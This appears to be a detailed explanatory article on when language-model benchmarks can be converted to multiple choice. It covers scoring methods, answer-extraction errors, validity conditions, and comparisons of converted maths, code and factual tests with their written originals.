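# Which AI benchmarks can be turned into multiple choice, and why translation and summarisation cannot

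## What does converting a benchmark to multiple choice involve?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some benchmarks have the model pick from several possible answers to each question. Others use open-ended generation, where the model receives only the question and writes its own answer. Multiple-choice tests are quick to run and easy to grade, while written answers are closer to what people want from these models. To make an open-ended benchmark faster to run, researchers can convert it to multiple choice by keeping its questions and adding a list of options to each.

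*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and describes each as a task and a metric that together represent some ability of interest. One example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems in a short free response, and the metric is exact match, which requires the model's final answer to be identical to the reference answer that the benchmark's makers approved. Exact match is by far the most common metric. Of the benchmarks in the review, 81.3% use it at least in part and 40.7% use no other metric.

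### How graders score written answers

A model that solves a word problem usually writes several lines of working, so a grading program has to find the final answer before checking it. The usual method is to ask the model to mark its answer in a set way, then search the text for that mark. Longer outputs need other metrics. Older metrics for translations and summaries count the word sequences that the output shares with a reference. For computer code, the grader runs the program against a set of tests. A newer option is to have a second language model, called a judge model, grade the output.

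All of these are ways around what Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, call the Key Problem. People can express the same idea in many ways, and the best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Conversion avoids the problem by limiting the possible answers to a set that a simple program can check.

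Even for school arithmetic, where the answer is one number, grading written text goes wrong surprisingly often. In *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran a large set of open models on GSM8K, with a prompt that asked for the final answer after four hash signs. The grader could not read a non-negligible share of the answers it marked wrong. Some models repeated a phrase endlessly, some left out the hash signs, and some wrote a computer program. Two of the published samples answer the same question, and both were marked wrong. In one, a small model repeats "$0.00 a day" until it runs out of room, which no grader could credit. In the other, a larger model writes a short Python program that would have printed the correct answer, 18, if anyone had run it.

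Models released since 2024 still have this problem. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models on 15 tasks and compared an extraction program's verdicts with those of a judge model that agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time. On mathematics with written answers, Llama-3 70B departed from the requested format more than 60% of the time. The extraction program underestimated the model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points, 29 of them because it could not read the answers. After extracting an answer, the program must also recognise that "2.00" and "2$" are the same.

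How much this matters depends on the extractor. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) describes a more forgiving one for GSM8K, which tries four patterns in turn and falls back on the last number in the text. It left fewer than 0.1% of answers unread. An extractor can also pick out the wrong part of the text. In a case from *Grading the Grader* (2026), a data-analysis system correctly computed 0.61, but the extractor took the 2 from the instruction to round to two decimal places. When every pattern fails, the answer is normally marked incorrect. The grading procedure in *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), for example, records unreadable answers separately but still counts them as incorrect.

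### One problem, converted

An open-ended benchmark might contain this question: "A baker makes 48 rolls. She sells 3 bags of 12 rolls each, and her children eat 4 of the rest. How many rolls are left?" The bags hold 36 rolls, which leaves 12, and the children eat 4, so the answer is 8.

To convert the question, a researcher keeps its wording and takes the reference answer, 8, as the key, the option that will count as correct. Next come the distractors, the wrong options. Zhang and colleagues collected theirs from the mistakes that models had made on the original written test, which gave them more than ten for every problem. For the baker, plausible mistakes are 12 (forgetting the children), 32 (subtracting only one bag) and 41 (subtracting 3 rolls in place of 3 bags). The researcher then shuffles the four numbers so that the position of the key gives nothing away:

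A. 32  
B. 12  
C. 8  
D. 41

A model scores one point for C and nothing for any other letter, and its benchmark score is the percentage of questions it gets right. A model that guesses at random will get about 25%, whereas on the written version it would get close to zero.

### Three ways of taking the test

A model can get quite different scores on the same four options, depending on how the evaluator determines which one it "picks". A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

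In label scoring, the prompt contains the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:", and the evaluator reads off the probability of each letter as the next token. If the model gives A 14%, B 22%, C 41% and D 8%, with the remaining 15% spread over the rest of the vocabulary, the evaluator records C. The evaluator can't misread a written answer because the model doesn't write one, but it can still check the wrong token. Zhang and colleagues point out that some models treat "A" and "A" with a space before it as different tokens, and that a popular evaluation script looked up the wrong one.

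In likelihood scoring the model never sees the list. The evaluator attaches each option in turn to the bare question and asks how probable the model finds that text as a continuation. For an answer of several tokens, the score is the sum of the logarithms of their probabilities, each computed with the question and the earlier tokens in view:

log P(answer | question) = log p(token 1 | question) + log p(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

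Every extra token lowers the sum of log-probabilities, which favours short answers. A two-token answer with a probability of 0.5 for each token has a total probability of 0.25, while a four-token answer with 0.6 for each token has a total of 0.13. Evaluators therefore often divide the sum by the number of tokens, which reverses the result in this example. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) raise a deeper objection in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, that a correct answer can be improbable because its wording is rare.

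The choice between label scoring and likelihood scoring can change results substantially. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on the same questions using both methods. On MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional subjects, the average score was 63.6% with label scoring and 40.1% with likelihood scoring. On HellaSwag, where the task is to find the most plausible continuation of a short scene, the average was 34.4% with label scoring and 70.8% with likelihood scoring. A question of the form "Which of the following…?" makes little sense without the list of options, while continuing a story is close to what models learn to do in training.

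The best scoring method also depends on the model. Biderman and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model, scored 72.4% on a set of easy science questions with likelihood scoring, but only 26.5%, hardly better than guessing, when it had to produce the letter. The low score was due to the format rather than a lack of scientific knowledge. For this reason, *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluations, provides for likelihood scoring with smaller models that have had no training beyond text prediction, and for lettered options with larger ones.

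The third method is to let the model write out its answer. The model sees the question and the options, works through the problem at any length, and ends with something like "The answer is C". According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), matching a written answer is standard for models that have gone through the later stages of training. This is often the only option because many companies that sell access to their models hide the probabilities that the other two methods need. But the grader then has to find the letter in free text, which reintroduces extraction errors. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that on multiple-choice tasks their extraction program put the accuracy of Qwen-3 32B almost 24 points too low, enough to drop it about 18 places among the 36 models.

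### What each way costs

Running a model once over a piece of text is called a forward pass, and the number of passes is a rough measure of how much compute a test takes. Writing an answer takes many passes because each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to produce one token, add it to the text, and run again for the next. The text of a multiple-choice option already exists, so a single pass gives the probability of every token in it.

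*From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025) compares how many passes through the model it takes to score answers and to write them. Scoring one given answer takes one pass, scoring K options takes K passes, and writing an answer of T tokens takes T passes, where T is usually much larger than K. In the paper's example, the question is "What is gravity?" and the answer is "Downward force on objects." Scoring that answer takes one pass, and comparing it with one wrong option takes two. Writing it takes five, four for the words and one for the marker that ends the text.

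Only likelihood scoring can require K passes. Label scoring needs one pass however many options there are, because a single pass gives the probabilities of all the letters at the next position. The baker's problem takes one pass with label scoring, up to four with likelihood scoring, and perhaps 150 for a written solution of 150 tokens. If every option is a single token, likelihood scoring can also be done in one pass. Running times depend on much else, but Zhang and colleagues report evaluations up to 30 times faster.

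None of this helps when the model writes out its reasoning before it names a letter. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that models write more when they see options than when they see the question alone. Typically they solve the problem first, and if their result is not on the list, they try again or go through the options one by one. The test therefore takes little compute only when the model has no room for working. For the baker's problem, it must arrive at 8 without writing down 36 or 12, which is a different and in some respects harder task than the original. Hangya and colleagues accordingly offer their converted tests only as a way to check on a model many times during its training with little compute, and they advise against giving up written tests altogether.

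### Rankings and single questions

Whether a converted test is good enough depends on what someone wants to conclude from its score. Validity is the degree to which the score supports that conclusion. A model that picks 8 from the list may have solved the problem, but it may also have guessed or used a shortcut that has nothing to do with rolls.

Researchers usually check a converted test against the original, and they can do this in two ways. System-level correlation measures whether the models that score high on one test also score high on the other. Item-level agreement measures how often a model gets the same question right in both forms or wrong in both. The following invented results are for three models that took 100 questions in both forms.

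| Model | Written score | Multiple-choice score | Right on both | Wrong on both | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Q | 50 | 60 | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| R | 70 | 75 | 55 | 10 | 65 |

R ranks first, Q second and P last on both tests, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.99. Yet for each model, the verdicts differ on 35 to 40 of the 100 questions. Some questions are marked correct only on one test and some only on the other, so the differences largely cancel out in the totals.

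Two unrelated tests would agree fairly often by luck, so 60 matching verdicts is less impressive than it sounds. Chandak and colleagues therefore use Scott's π, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none beyond chance. Model Q gets 55% of its answers right on average across the two tests, so chance alone would produce the same verdict on 0.55² + 0.45², or about 50.5%, of the questions. Its π is (0.60 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or roughly 0.19.

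Either test is good enough for finding out which of the three models is best, but the multiple-choice result is weak evidence of whether Q can solve a particular kind of problem. The written test may be inaccurate too, since some of the disagreements could be correct answers that the grader failed to read.

### Which benchmarks the method covers

The baker's problem can be converted because it has one right answer, short enough to list beside three wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues write that their method applies only to benchmarks with "short, unique ground truth answers", and not to other open-ended tasks such as machine translation and summarisation. They left to future work the question of whether those tasks could also be tested more efficiently in multiple-choice form.

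## What must be true of a task for the conversion to keep its meaning?

Zhang and colleagues restricted their method to short, unique answers. This restriction works well as a rule of thumb, but it doesn't explain why arithmetic can be converted to multiple choice and translation can't. Chandak and colleagues give a more exact account, in which every question Q has a valid-answer set A_Q containing all the outputs that would count as correct. A model answers Q with a response R, and the grader has to decide whether R belongs to A_Q. For the baker's problem, A_Q contains "8", "eight rolls" and every longer solution that arrives at that number, which is more than anyone could list.

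In a multiple-choice test, the model receives Q with one member of A_Q (the key) and several texts from outside A_Q (the distractors). This makes grading trivial, but the model now only has to distinguish one member of A_Q from a few non-members instead of producing a member itself.

### Why choosing can be easier than writing

The options for the baker's problem were 32, 12, 8 and 41. A model that calculates that the bags leave 12 rolls, and registers that the children then ate some, can pick 8 without subtracting 4, because 8 is the only option below 12.

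Chandak and colleagues generalise the comparison by imagining a perfect solver for each kind of task. A perfect verifier, which can tell whether any given answer is correct, could pass every multiple-choice test by checking the options one at a time. A perfect chooser could not do the verifier's job, because it relies on a guarantee that one of the options is correct, and there is no such guarantee when it is given a single answer to check.

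When a task has only one right answer, writing it is at least as hard as choosing it, since a model that can write the answer can also find it in the list. This need not hold when there are many right answers, because judging someone else's borderline answer may be harder than writing a safe one. A correct answer also becomes easier to produce as the share of correct strings grows. If one string in a thousand were correct, someone with a perfect verifier could produce a correct answer by drawing strings at random and checking each, which would take about a thousand draws on average.

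A conversion keeps its meaning if a model that picks the correct option could usually have written a correct answer, and vice versa. This requires that all correct answers be equivalent and that someone be able to tell when two answers are equivalent. Every distractor must be certainly wrong, and the options must not make the problem much easier. Finally, correctness must be the only thing that matters in judging an answer.

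### One answer in many wordings

The set of valid answers can be any size if they all amount to the same answer, as "8" and "eight rolls" do. But "Name a prime number between 10 and 20" has four different right answers: 11, 13, 17 and 19. Listing 12, 13, 15 and 18 as options changes the question to "Which of these is prime?" A model that would have written 17 must now test the listed numbers instead.

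Zhang and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. They dropped a small number of questions because extracting the answer from the official solution produced either no answer or more than one.

Many questions written for multiple choice have no single answer until the reader sees the options. *Open-LLM-Leaderboard* (2024) deleted the options from multiple-choice questions and found that some were incomplete without them. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) searched MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, for questions that contain phrases such as "which of the following" or stop mid-sentence. Removing those questions cut the test from 12,032 questions to 7,130.

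A text search can't determine whether the remaining questions have a unique answer. Chandak and colleagues had two people judge this for 800 MMLU-Pro questions that had already passed an automatic filter, and only 493 satisfied both. In GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, 126 of the 198 questions satisfied both. The number of MMLU-Pro questions on law, psychology and history fell especially sharply.

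### Telling when two answers are the same

Whoever builds the test must be able to recognise the correct answer when it is written in a different form. Otherwise the options might include both 1/2 and 0.5, and a model could be marked wrong for choosing a correct option. To check for this in MATH, Zhang and colleagues ran the collected answers through SymPy, a symbolic algebra program that can show that (x − 1)(x + 1) and x² − 1 are equal.

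The grader of the written version must also be able to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, by tairc, describes a case from February 2025. Hugging Face, a company that ran a public ranking of open models, found that its grader had rejected correct answers to hard MATH problems because of their formatting. After the company re-scored 3,751 submissions, the average on those problems rose by 4.66 percentage points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. Anyone who had compared a multiple-choice version with the earlier scores would have mistaken some of the grader's errors for effects of the conversion.

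Ordinary language has no equivalent of SymPy. Raman and colleagues give the example of a legal question about whether a state court should look to federal or state law. Two of the options begin "State law, because" and then give different reasons. If the model didn't see the options, a grader would have to decide whether its own reason matches the one in the key. The researchers' rule-based program couldn't do that, so they scored such questions only in formats where the model saw the options.

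### Distractors that are certainly wrong

In arithmetic, every number except the right one is wrong, so a program can produce distractors without an expert. When a question has several defensible answers, a distractor may be one of them.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 866 questions that a model must answer as a writer from a particular setting between 1831 and 1930 would have. One question asks how central the British official Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India. The model has to answer as an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922, whose own text credits Indians themselves. One distractor, from an 1882 colonial government report, credits Macaulay, and it is wrong only because the question specifies whose view to give.

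Even with that instruction, some answers fit the setting better than others. Underwood and colleagues rank possible answers to such questions by comparing them in pairs, and acknowledge that a strong distractor could in theory rank above an authentic passage. If A_Q has no clear boundary, a model can only look for the best option on the list. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) makes the similar point that success on multiple choice in general may mean picking the least incorrect option.

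### Options that give little away

Blind guessing is the simplest way in which a list of options can raise a score, and its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses among n options on the rest. It gets one in n of those right by luck:

observed score = k + (1 − k)/n

A model that can answer 40% of the questions without seeing the options, and guesses among four options on the rest, scores 0.40 + 0.60/4, or 55%. If it can always rule out two distractors before guessing, it scores 0.40 + 0.60/2, or 70%. Another model that can answer 50% without seeing the options but can't rule out any distractors scores 62.5%, so it ranks below the first model even though it can answer more questions unaided.

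Running the formula backwards removes the effect of blind guessing:

k = (observed score − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

The formula (score − 0.25)/0.75 converts the observed 55% to 40%, which is correct. It converts the observed 70% to 60%, which is 20 points too high, because it assumes that the model guessed among all four options. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes a rescaling of this kind, in which random guessing scores zero.

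Exam designers have long used an equivalent rule, which subtracts a fraction of the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. With four options the fraction is one third, so 55 right and 45 wrong gives a score of 55 − 15 = 40. Frary explains in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* that examiners tell candidates to leave a question blank if they can't rule out any of the choices, but to guess if they can. Candidates therefore still get credit for partial knowledge. That may be reasonable in an exam, but it is a problem for a converted benchmark if ruling out options takes a different skill from answering the question.

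Raman and colleagues used the guessing formula to look for such skills in 27 models on 15 benchmarks. From each model's written score, they calculated the multiple-choice score it should get if it guessed blindly whenever it didn't know the answer. Nearly every model beat that score when it could reason with the options in view. Multiple choice remained a good stand-in for the written test when models reasoned about the question before seeing the options. How much the options help therefore depends on how an evaluator runs the test as well as on the task. Holding back the options doesn't work well for models that always reason before answering, since they can start reasoning again once the options appear.

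### Working backwards from the options

Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. One example is the question "Which positive number x satisfies x² + 3x = 40?" To solve it from scratch, a model can rewrite the equation as x² + 3x − 40 = 0, look for two numbers that multiply to −40 and add up to 3, and find 8 and −5. The equation becomes (x + 8)(x − 5) = 0, so the positive solution is 5.

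Suppose the options are 4, 5, 8 and 10. The model can put each number into the equation. For 4 the left side is 16 + 12 = 28, which is too small, and for 5 it is 25 + 15 = 40. The model has found the key by squaring, multiplying and adding, without knowing how to solve a quadratic equation. The same can happen with factorising, because multiplying out is easier, and with integration, because differentiating is easier. The baker's problem is less vulnerable because checking 8 means adding 36, 4 and 8 to get 48, which is about as much work as finding the answer.

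People also work backwards, sometimes without a list of options. Bennett, Berger and colleagues (1996), in *Differences in Strategies Used to Solve Stem-Equivalent … Items*, gave people word problems from an American university entrance test with and without options. Participants often solved the written versions by estimating a plausible answer and checking it against the question. Where the format made a large difference to difficulty, the options often left out the wrong answers that people had first reached, so not finding their answer could warn them that they had made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by using models' real mistakes as distractors. If a model leaves out the baker's children and gets 12, then 12 will be among the options.

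A test's total score can keep its meaning even if conversion affects some of its questions. In *A Comparison of Open-Ended and Multiple-Choice Question Formats*, Bridgeman (1993) compared the two formats on the mathematics section of an American graduate admissions test. The format affected results on some individual questions, but total scores in both formats had very similar correlations with other test scores and with university grades.

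For longer texts, recognising a good answer can be much easier than producing one. Underwood and colleagues decided against multiple choice for their historical benchmark because it would work only if the two were roughly equally difficult. To test this, they took answers that had earned less than half marks and showed each one, beside an authentic answer, to the model that had written it. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, rejected their own text 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

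Options can also make a problem harder. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes an experiment with HiToM, a set of stories that test whether a model can track what characters believe about each other's beliefs. Reasoning models improved substantially when the researchers removed the options. With options, these models had often stopped following the story step by step and searched for reasons to support one of the choices. Non-reasoning models relied on the options and lost that help without them. Converting a test can therefore change the ranking of the two kinds of model, even if the average score barely changes.

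### When only correctness matters

A multiple-choice test records only the letter the model chose, not how it would have expressed the answer. This is enough for the baker's problem, but it leaves out a lot when a good answer has to be complete, well supported or well written.

*LongAudioSpan* (2026) shows the loss on questions about long audio recordings, which five commercial models answered both as multiple choice and in writing. Graders scored the written answers against a rubric that allowed partial credit. These answers averaged only 53.8 out of 100 on questions where the model had picked the right option, but still averaged 34.1 where it had picked a wrong one. About 39% of all written answers were partly right, which a single letter can't express. In another 19% of cases the model succeeded only on the multiple-choice version, and in 6% only on the written one. On one question that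 involved summarisation, all five models wrote the right answer, but four then chose a more dramatic wrong option over it.

Underwood and colleagues give partial credit for 346 of their 866 questions. A judge model compares each new answer with several texts whose relative quality is already known, then places the answer on a scale where authentic answers average 90. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1 on questions of knowledge and inference, which mostly have one right answer, and 71.4 on writing passages that might have appeared in a given setting. The two scales differ somewhat, so part of the gap may come from the scoring rather than the difficulty of the tasks. Multiple-choice scoring, which marks each answer right or wrong, would have hidden the degrees of quality reflected in the writing score.

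### A unique answer and a checkable one

Unique answers and checkable answers are easy to confuse. An answer is unique if all correct responses amount to the same thing, and checkable if a reliable procedure can decide whether any given response is correct. The baker's problem has both properties, but many tasks have only one of them.

If the task is to draw a network of points and links in which the shortest route from A to B has exactly three links, there are endlessly many correct responses. A program can check any of them quickly by finding the shortest route. Chandak and colleagues point out that comparing the response with a reference network is a worse method. The program would have to work out whether the two networks have the same structure under different labels, which can be harder than finding a route. If the structures differ, the response may still be correct, so the test would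 need every correct network as a reference.

The opposite is also common. The question "In what year did this village get its first post office?" has one answer. A grader can't check a response by reasoning from the question, but can easily check it against the reference year.

Many different programs can solve the same problem, and a grader can run each one against a set of tests. Zhang and colleagues wanted to convert two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, but listing whole programs as options would have made the questions extremely long and unnatural, so they changed the task. In their version, PythonIO, the model sees a program and an input and has to choose the output. Only one output is correct, and running the program shows what it is. They also removed duplicate distractors and any that Python couldn't evaluate. The new task suits multiple choice well, but it tests whether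 a model can follow a program rather than write one. Zhang and colleagues say the scores are not directly comparable with those from the original benchmarks.

### Applying the conditions to common tasks

The entries below are judgements about typical questions, and a particular benchmark may do better or worse.

| Task | One answer | Sameness can be decided | Distractors certainly wrong | Options give little away | Only correctness matters |
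|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Symbolic mathematics | Usually | Usually, with algebra software | Yes, once equal forms are gone | Often not | Yes |
| Factual questions | If specific enough | Usually | Usually | Partly | Yes |
| Reading comprehension | Depends on the question | Sometimes | With careful writing | Partly | For short answers |
| Program output prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
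| Program writing | No | No general method | If they fail a test | No | Mostly |
| Proof | No | Rarely | If a step fails | No | Mostly |
| Translation | No | No | Only with clear errors | Unlikely | No |
| Summarisation | No | No | Only with clear errors | Unlikely | No |

A researcher can repair some of these failures by correcting for blind guessing, replacing a doubtful distractor or rewording a vague factual question. But changing the distractors will not give a proof or a program a single right form, and a sentence has many good translations that differ in quality. Many proofs and programs can still be checked directly, since software can verify a proof written in a formal language and tests can expose a faulty program.

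Reading comprehension is the hardest task to classify because its questions vary so much. "In which city does the narrator live?" has a short answer that a grader can compare with the passage, while "Why does the narrator leave?" may have several. *A Comparison of Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Questions* (Ward, Dupree and Carlson, 1987) used a design that suits this variety. Undergraduates answered four to eight questions on each passage, half with options and half in their own words, and the questions were balanced by the kind of information processing they required. A benchmark builder could use the same design to find out which kinds of reading question keep their meaning when converted, instead of accepting or rejecting the whole test.

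## How closely do converted maths, code and factual tests track the originals?

Most of the evidence comes from two studies. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues converted mathematics and programming tests to multiple choice and ran 60 fully trained models on them. A year later, Hangya and colleagues used tests of mathematics, general knowledge, reading and code to track models during training. In both studies, models that did better on an original test usually did better on its multiple-choice version too. This agreement depends heavily on which models are compared, and it can disappear among models of similar strength.

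### GSM-MC and its distractors

GSM-MC is Zhang and colleagues' multiple-choice version of GSM8K. They built it when many open models still failed most grade-school word problems, so they had plenty of wrong answers to use as distractors. They ran the 60 models on the 1,319 test problems and kept every wrong answer that the grader could read. From this pool they made versions with two to eight options and used label scoring for all of them. The correlation with the written scores fell from 0.88 with two options to 0.85 with four and 0.80 with eight, even though adding options makes blind guessing harder.

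Another flaw in the two-option version was that some models favoured A and others B whatever the question, so the position of the correct answer largely determined which models got a question right. With four or more options, the pattern of which models solved which questions looked much more like that on the written test, and the researchers settled on four.

They then made ten versions of the four-option test, each with newly drawn distractors in a new order. A model's score typically varied by about one percentage point between versions, and the average correlation with the written scores was 0.859. When they replaced the models' mistakes with random numbers close to the right answer, the scores were just as stable but the correlation fell to 0.705. For the baker's problem, their rule would allow any number from −12 to 28, including negative numbers of rolls, so the options would often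 leave out the mistakes models make.

Real mistakes can be implausible too. In one published question about how many hair clips a girl sold to her friends over two months, the options are 30040, 84, 72 and 96.

The correlation also changes with the set of models. In an earlier version of the paper, which used just over 50 models, Zhang and colleagues reported correlations of 0.791 for distractors made by a model and 0.550 for random numbers.

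### Scores without written working

The paper's appendix lists exact GSM-MC scores, but the written scores appear only in charts. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), which introduces a family of open models, gives written GSM8K scores for several of the same models. The third column below shows what each model would score with four options per question if it got the same questions right and guessed at random on the rest.

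| Model | GSM8K, written (%) | Same knowledge plus guessing (%) | GSM-MC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 93.0 | 94.8 | 61.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.0 | 87.3 | 49.6 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 82.7 | 87.0 | 52.3 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 79.5 | 84.6 | 53.3 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 76.8 | 82.6 | 50.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 62.5 | 71.9 | 38.4 |
| Phi-2 | 57.2 | 67.9 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 56.0 | 67.0 | 33.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 46.4 | 59.8 | 37.3 |
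| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 38.4 | 53.8 | 28.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 17.7 | 38.3 | 26.5 |

Every model scored 12 to 38 points below the figure in the third column. This is probably because label scoring leaves no room for written working, so a model has to do every step of the problem in a single forward pass. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved 93% of the problems when it could write out its working, but got only about 61% right under label scoring, even counting lucky guesses.

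Some of the gap may come from differences between the two research groups' prompts and graders. Published GSM8K scores for the same model can vary a good deal. For example, the Qwen2 report gives Mistral-7B 52.2%, while *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives it 36.2%, so the table omits that model.

Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice performance stays close to written performance when models reason before seeing the options, which supports the explanation about working. They tested models up to OpenAI's o3 on benchmarks including GSM8K and MATH. But according to *It is time to move on from MCQs for LLM Evaluations*, a post announcing the paper by Chandak and colleagues, multiple choice costs more than written answers when models reason.

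### Why a high correlation says little about close rivals

Correlations tend to be higher when the models differ more in strength, because even a crude test can separate them. Of the 60 models tested on GSM-MC, 26 scored below 27%, about what guessing would give, while the best scored 61%.

Across the eleven models in the table, the correlation between the written and GSM-MC scores is 0.92. Among the four that scored between 46% and 63% on the written test (Qwen1.5-7B, Phi-2, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B), it is −0.07. Four models are too few for a reliable estimate, but some of the reversals in ranking are large. Phi-2 is 11 points ahead of Gemma-7B on the written test and 6 points behind it on GSM-MC. Llama-3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B also swap places, so someone using GSM-MC to choose between the models in either pair would pick the wrong one.

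The same problem affects other substitutes that take less compute to run. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) uses results from hundreds of models to examine benchmarks cut down to a small number of questions. The short version agrees with the full one about which of two models is better more often when their scores are further apart.

Comparisons between the strongest models are harder still, because their scores cluster near the maximum. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) describes pairs of recent models that each got at least 171 of 180 questions right and differed by a single answer. Scores on GSM8K itself have been near the maximum since at least 2024, when Qwen2.5-32B scored 92.9% before the training that turns a model into an assistant.

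### MATH-MC and PythonIO

MATH-MC is a multiple-choice version of MATH, a set of competition problems. To build it, Zhang and colleagues collected mistakes from five families of models. They used SymPy to remove any collected answer that was equivalent to the reference answer, such as 2/8 for 1/4.

Checking with SymPy doesn't show whether a wrong answer is tempting. One published example describes a spinner with three parts. It lands on A with probability 1/3 and on B with probability 5/12, and the task is to give the probability of C as a common fraction. The options are 1/12, (1 − 5/12)/12, 1/4 and 1/1.67. All three distractors are wrong, but two of them aren't common fractions, so a model can rule them out by their form and choose between 1/12 and 1/4.

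The researchers did not compare MATH-MC with written MATH, either on total scores or question by question, but they expected their GSM8K findings to carry over. The Qwen2 report again gives some reason for caution about closely matched models. Llama-3-70B leads Qwen1.5-72B on written MATH, 42.5% to 34.1%, but trails it on MATH-MC, 54.0% to 55.9%.

PythonIO departs further from its originals because it asks for a program's output. In one question, the model sees a program that deletes the first and last occurrence of a letter from a word, and has to choose the output for the word "hello" and the letter "l". The options are "hell", "heo", "helo" and "hello". To find the correct answer, the model has to trace two deletions, from "hello" to "helo" and then to "heo".

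A model's skill at writing programs can differ from its skill at following them. In the Qwen2 report, the small model Phi-2 scored 47.6% on HumanEval, one of the two programming tests from which PythonIO was built, and Llama-3-70B scored 48.2%. On PythonIO, Phi-2 scored 29.8%, not far above guessing, and Llama-3-70B scored 59.9%. On MBPP, the other source, they scored 55.0% and 70.4%, also a smaller gap than on PythonIO. A developer who relied on PythonIO would badly underestimate how well Phi-2 writes short programs.

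### Following models through training

Hangya and colleagues studied a different use, which is checking whether each copy of a model saved during training, called a checkpoint, is better than the last. They used eight open base models, which are trained only to predict text: three sizes of Pythia, two of OLMo, and one each of OLMo-2, Amber and Crystal. The models had between 1 and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

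The researchers compared three low-compute formats with the written versions of GSM8K, TriviaQA (general knowledge), SQuAD (questions about a passage) and HumanEval (in six programming languages). Two were multiple choice with likelihood scoring, adjusted for length. One used plausible distractors written by another language model, and the other used random distractors taken from the answers to other questions. For the question "Which was the first European country to abolish capital punishment?", where the answer key gives Norway, the plausible distractors were Germany, Italy and Poland, and the random ones were Chicago Bears, Ballet and 6. The third format had no distractors and recorded only the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

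For GSM8K, the options were full worked solutions, which give a model some help by showing intermediate steps that GSM-MC's options leave out. The researchers also tried options that were only numbers, as in GSM-MC.

The table below gives three correlations between the multiple-choice and written scores. "Within models" is the correlation across each model's own checkpoints, averaged over the models. "Pooled" is the correlation across all models' checkpoints together. "Model ranking" compares how the two sets of scores rank the models, using each model's average over training, with the p-value in brackets.

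| Written test | Cheap version | Within models | Pooled | Model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Plausible distractors | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.90 (0.04) |
| GSM8K | Random distractors | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.90 (0.04) |
| GSM8K | Correct answer alone | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 (0.04) |
| GSM8K | GSM-MC, numbers only | 0.48 | 0.90 | 1.00 (0.00) |
| GSM8K | Correct number alone | 0.13 | −0.08 | 0.50 (0.39) |
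| TriviaQA | Plausible distractors | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.90 (0.04) |
| TriviaQA | Random distractors | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.00 (0.00) |
| TriviaQA | Correct answer alone | −0.58 | −0.17 | −0.90 (0.04) |
| TriviaQA | MMLU instead | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.90 (0.04) |
| SQuAD | Distractors from same passage | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 (0.10) |
| SQuAD | More such distractors | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.80 (0.10) |
| SQuAD | Correct answer alone | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.80 (0.10) |
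| SQuAD | BoolQ instead | 0.79 | 0.09 | −0.30 (0.62) |
| HumanEval | Faulty code as distractor | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.70 (0.23) |
| HumanEval | Random distractors | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 (0.17) |
| HumanEval | Correct code alone | −0.19 | −0.03 | −0.43 (0.15) |

Scores on most of the multiple-choice versions rose and fell with scores on the written tests. Plausible and random distractors worked about equally well overall, although random ones were better for the smaller models and plausible ones slightly better for the larger. Hangya and colleagues suggest that weaker models give answers that have little to do with the question, so even an irrelevant option can mislead them, while stronger models tend to make small mistakes.

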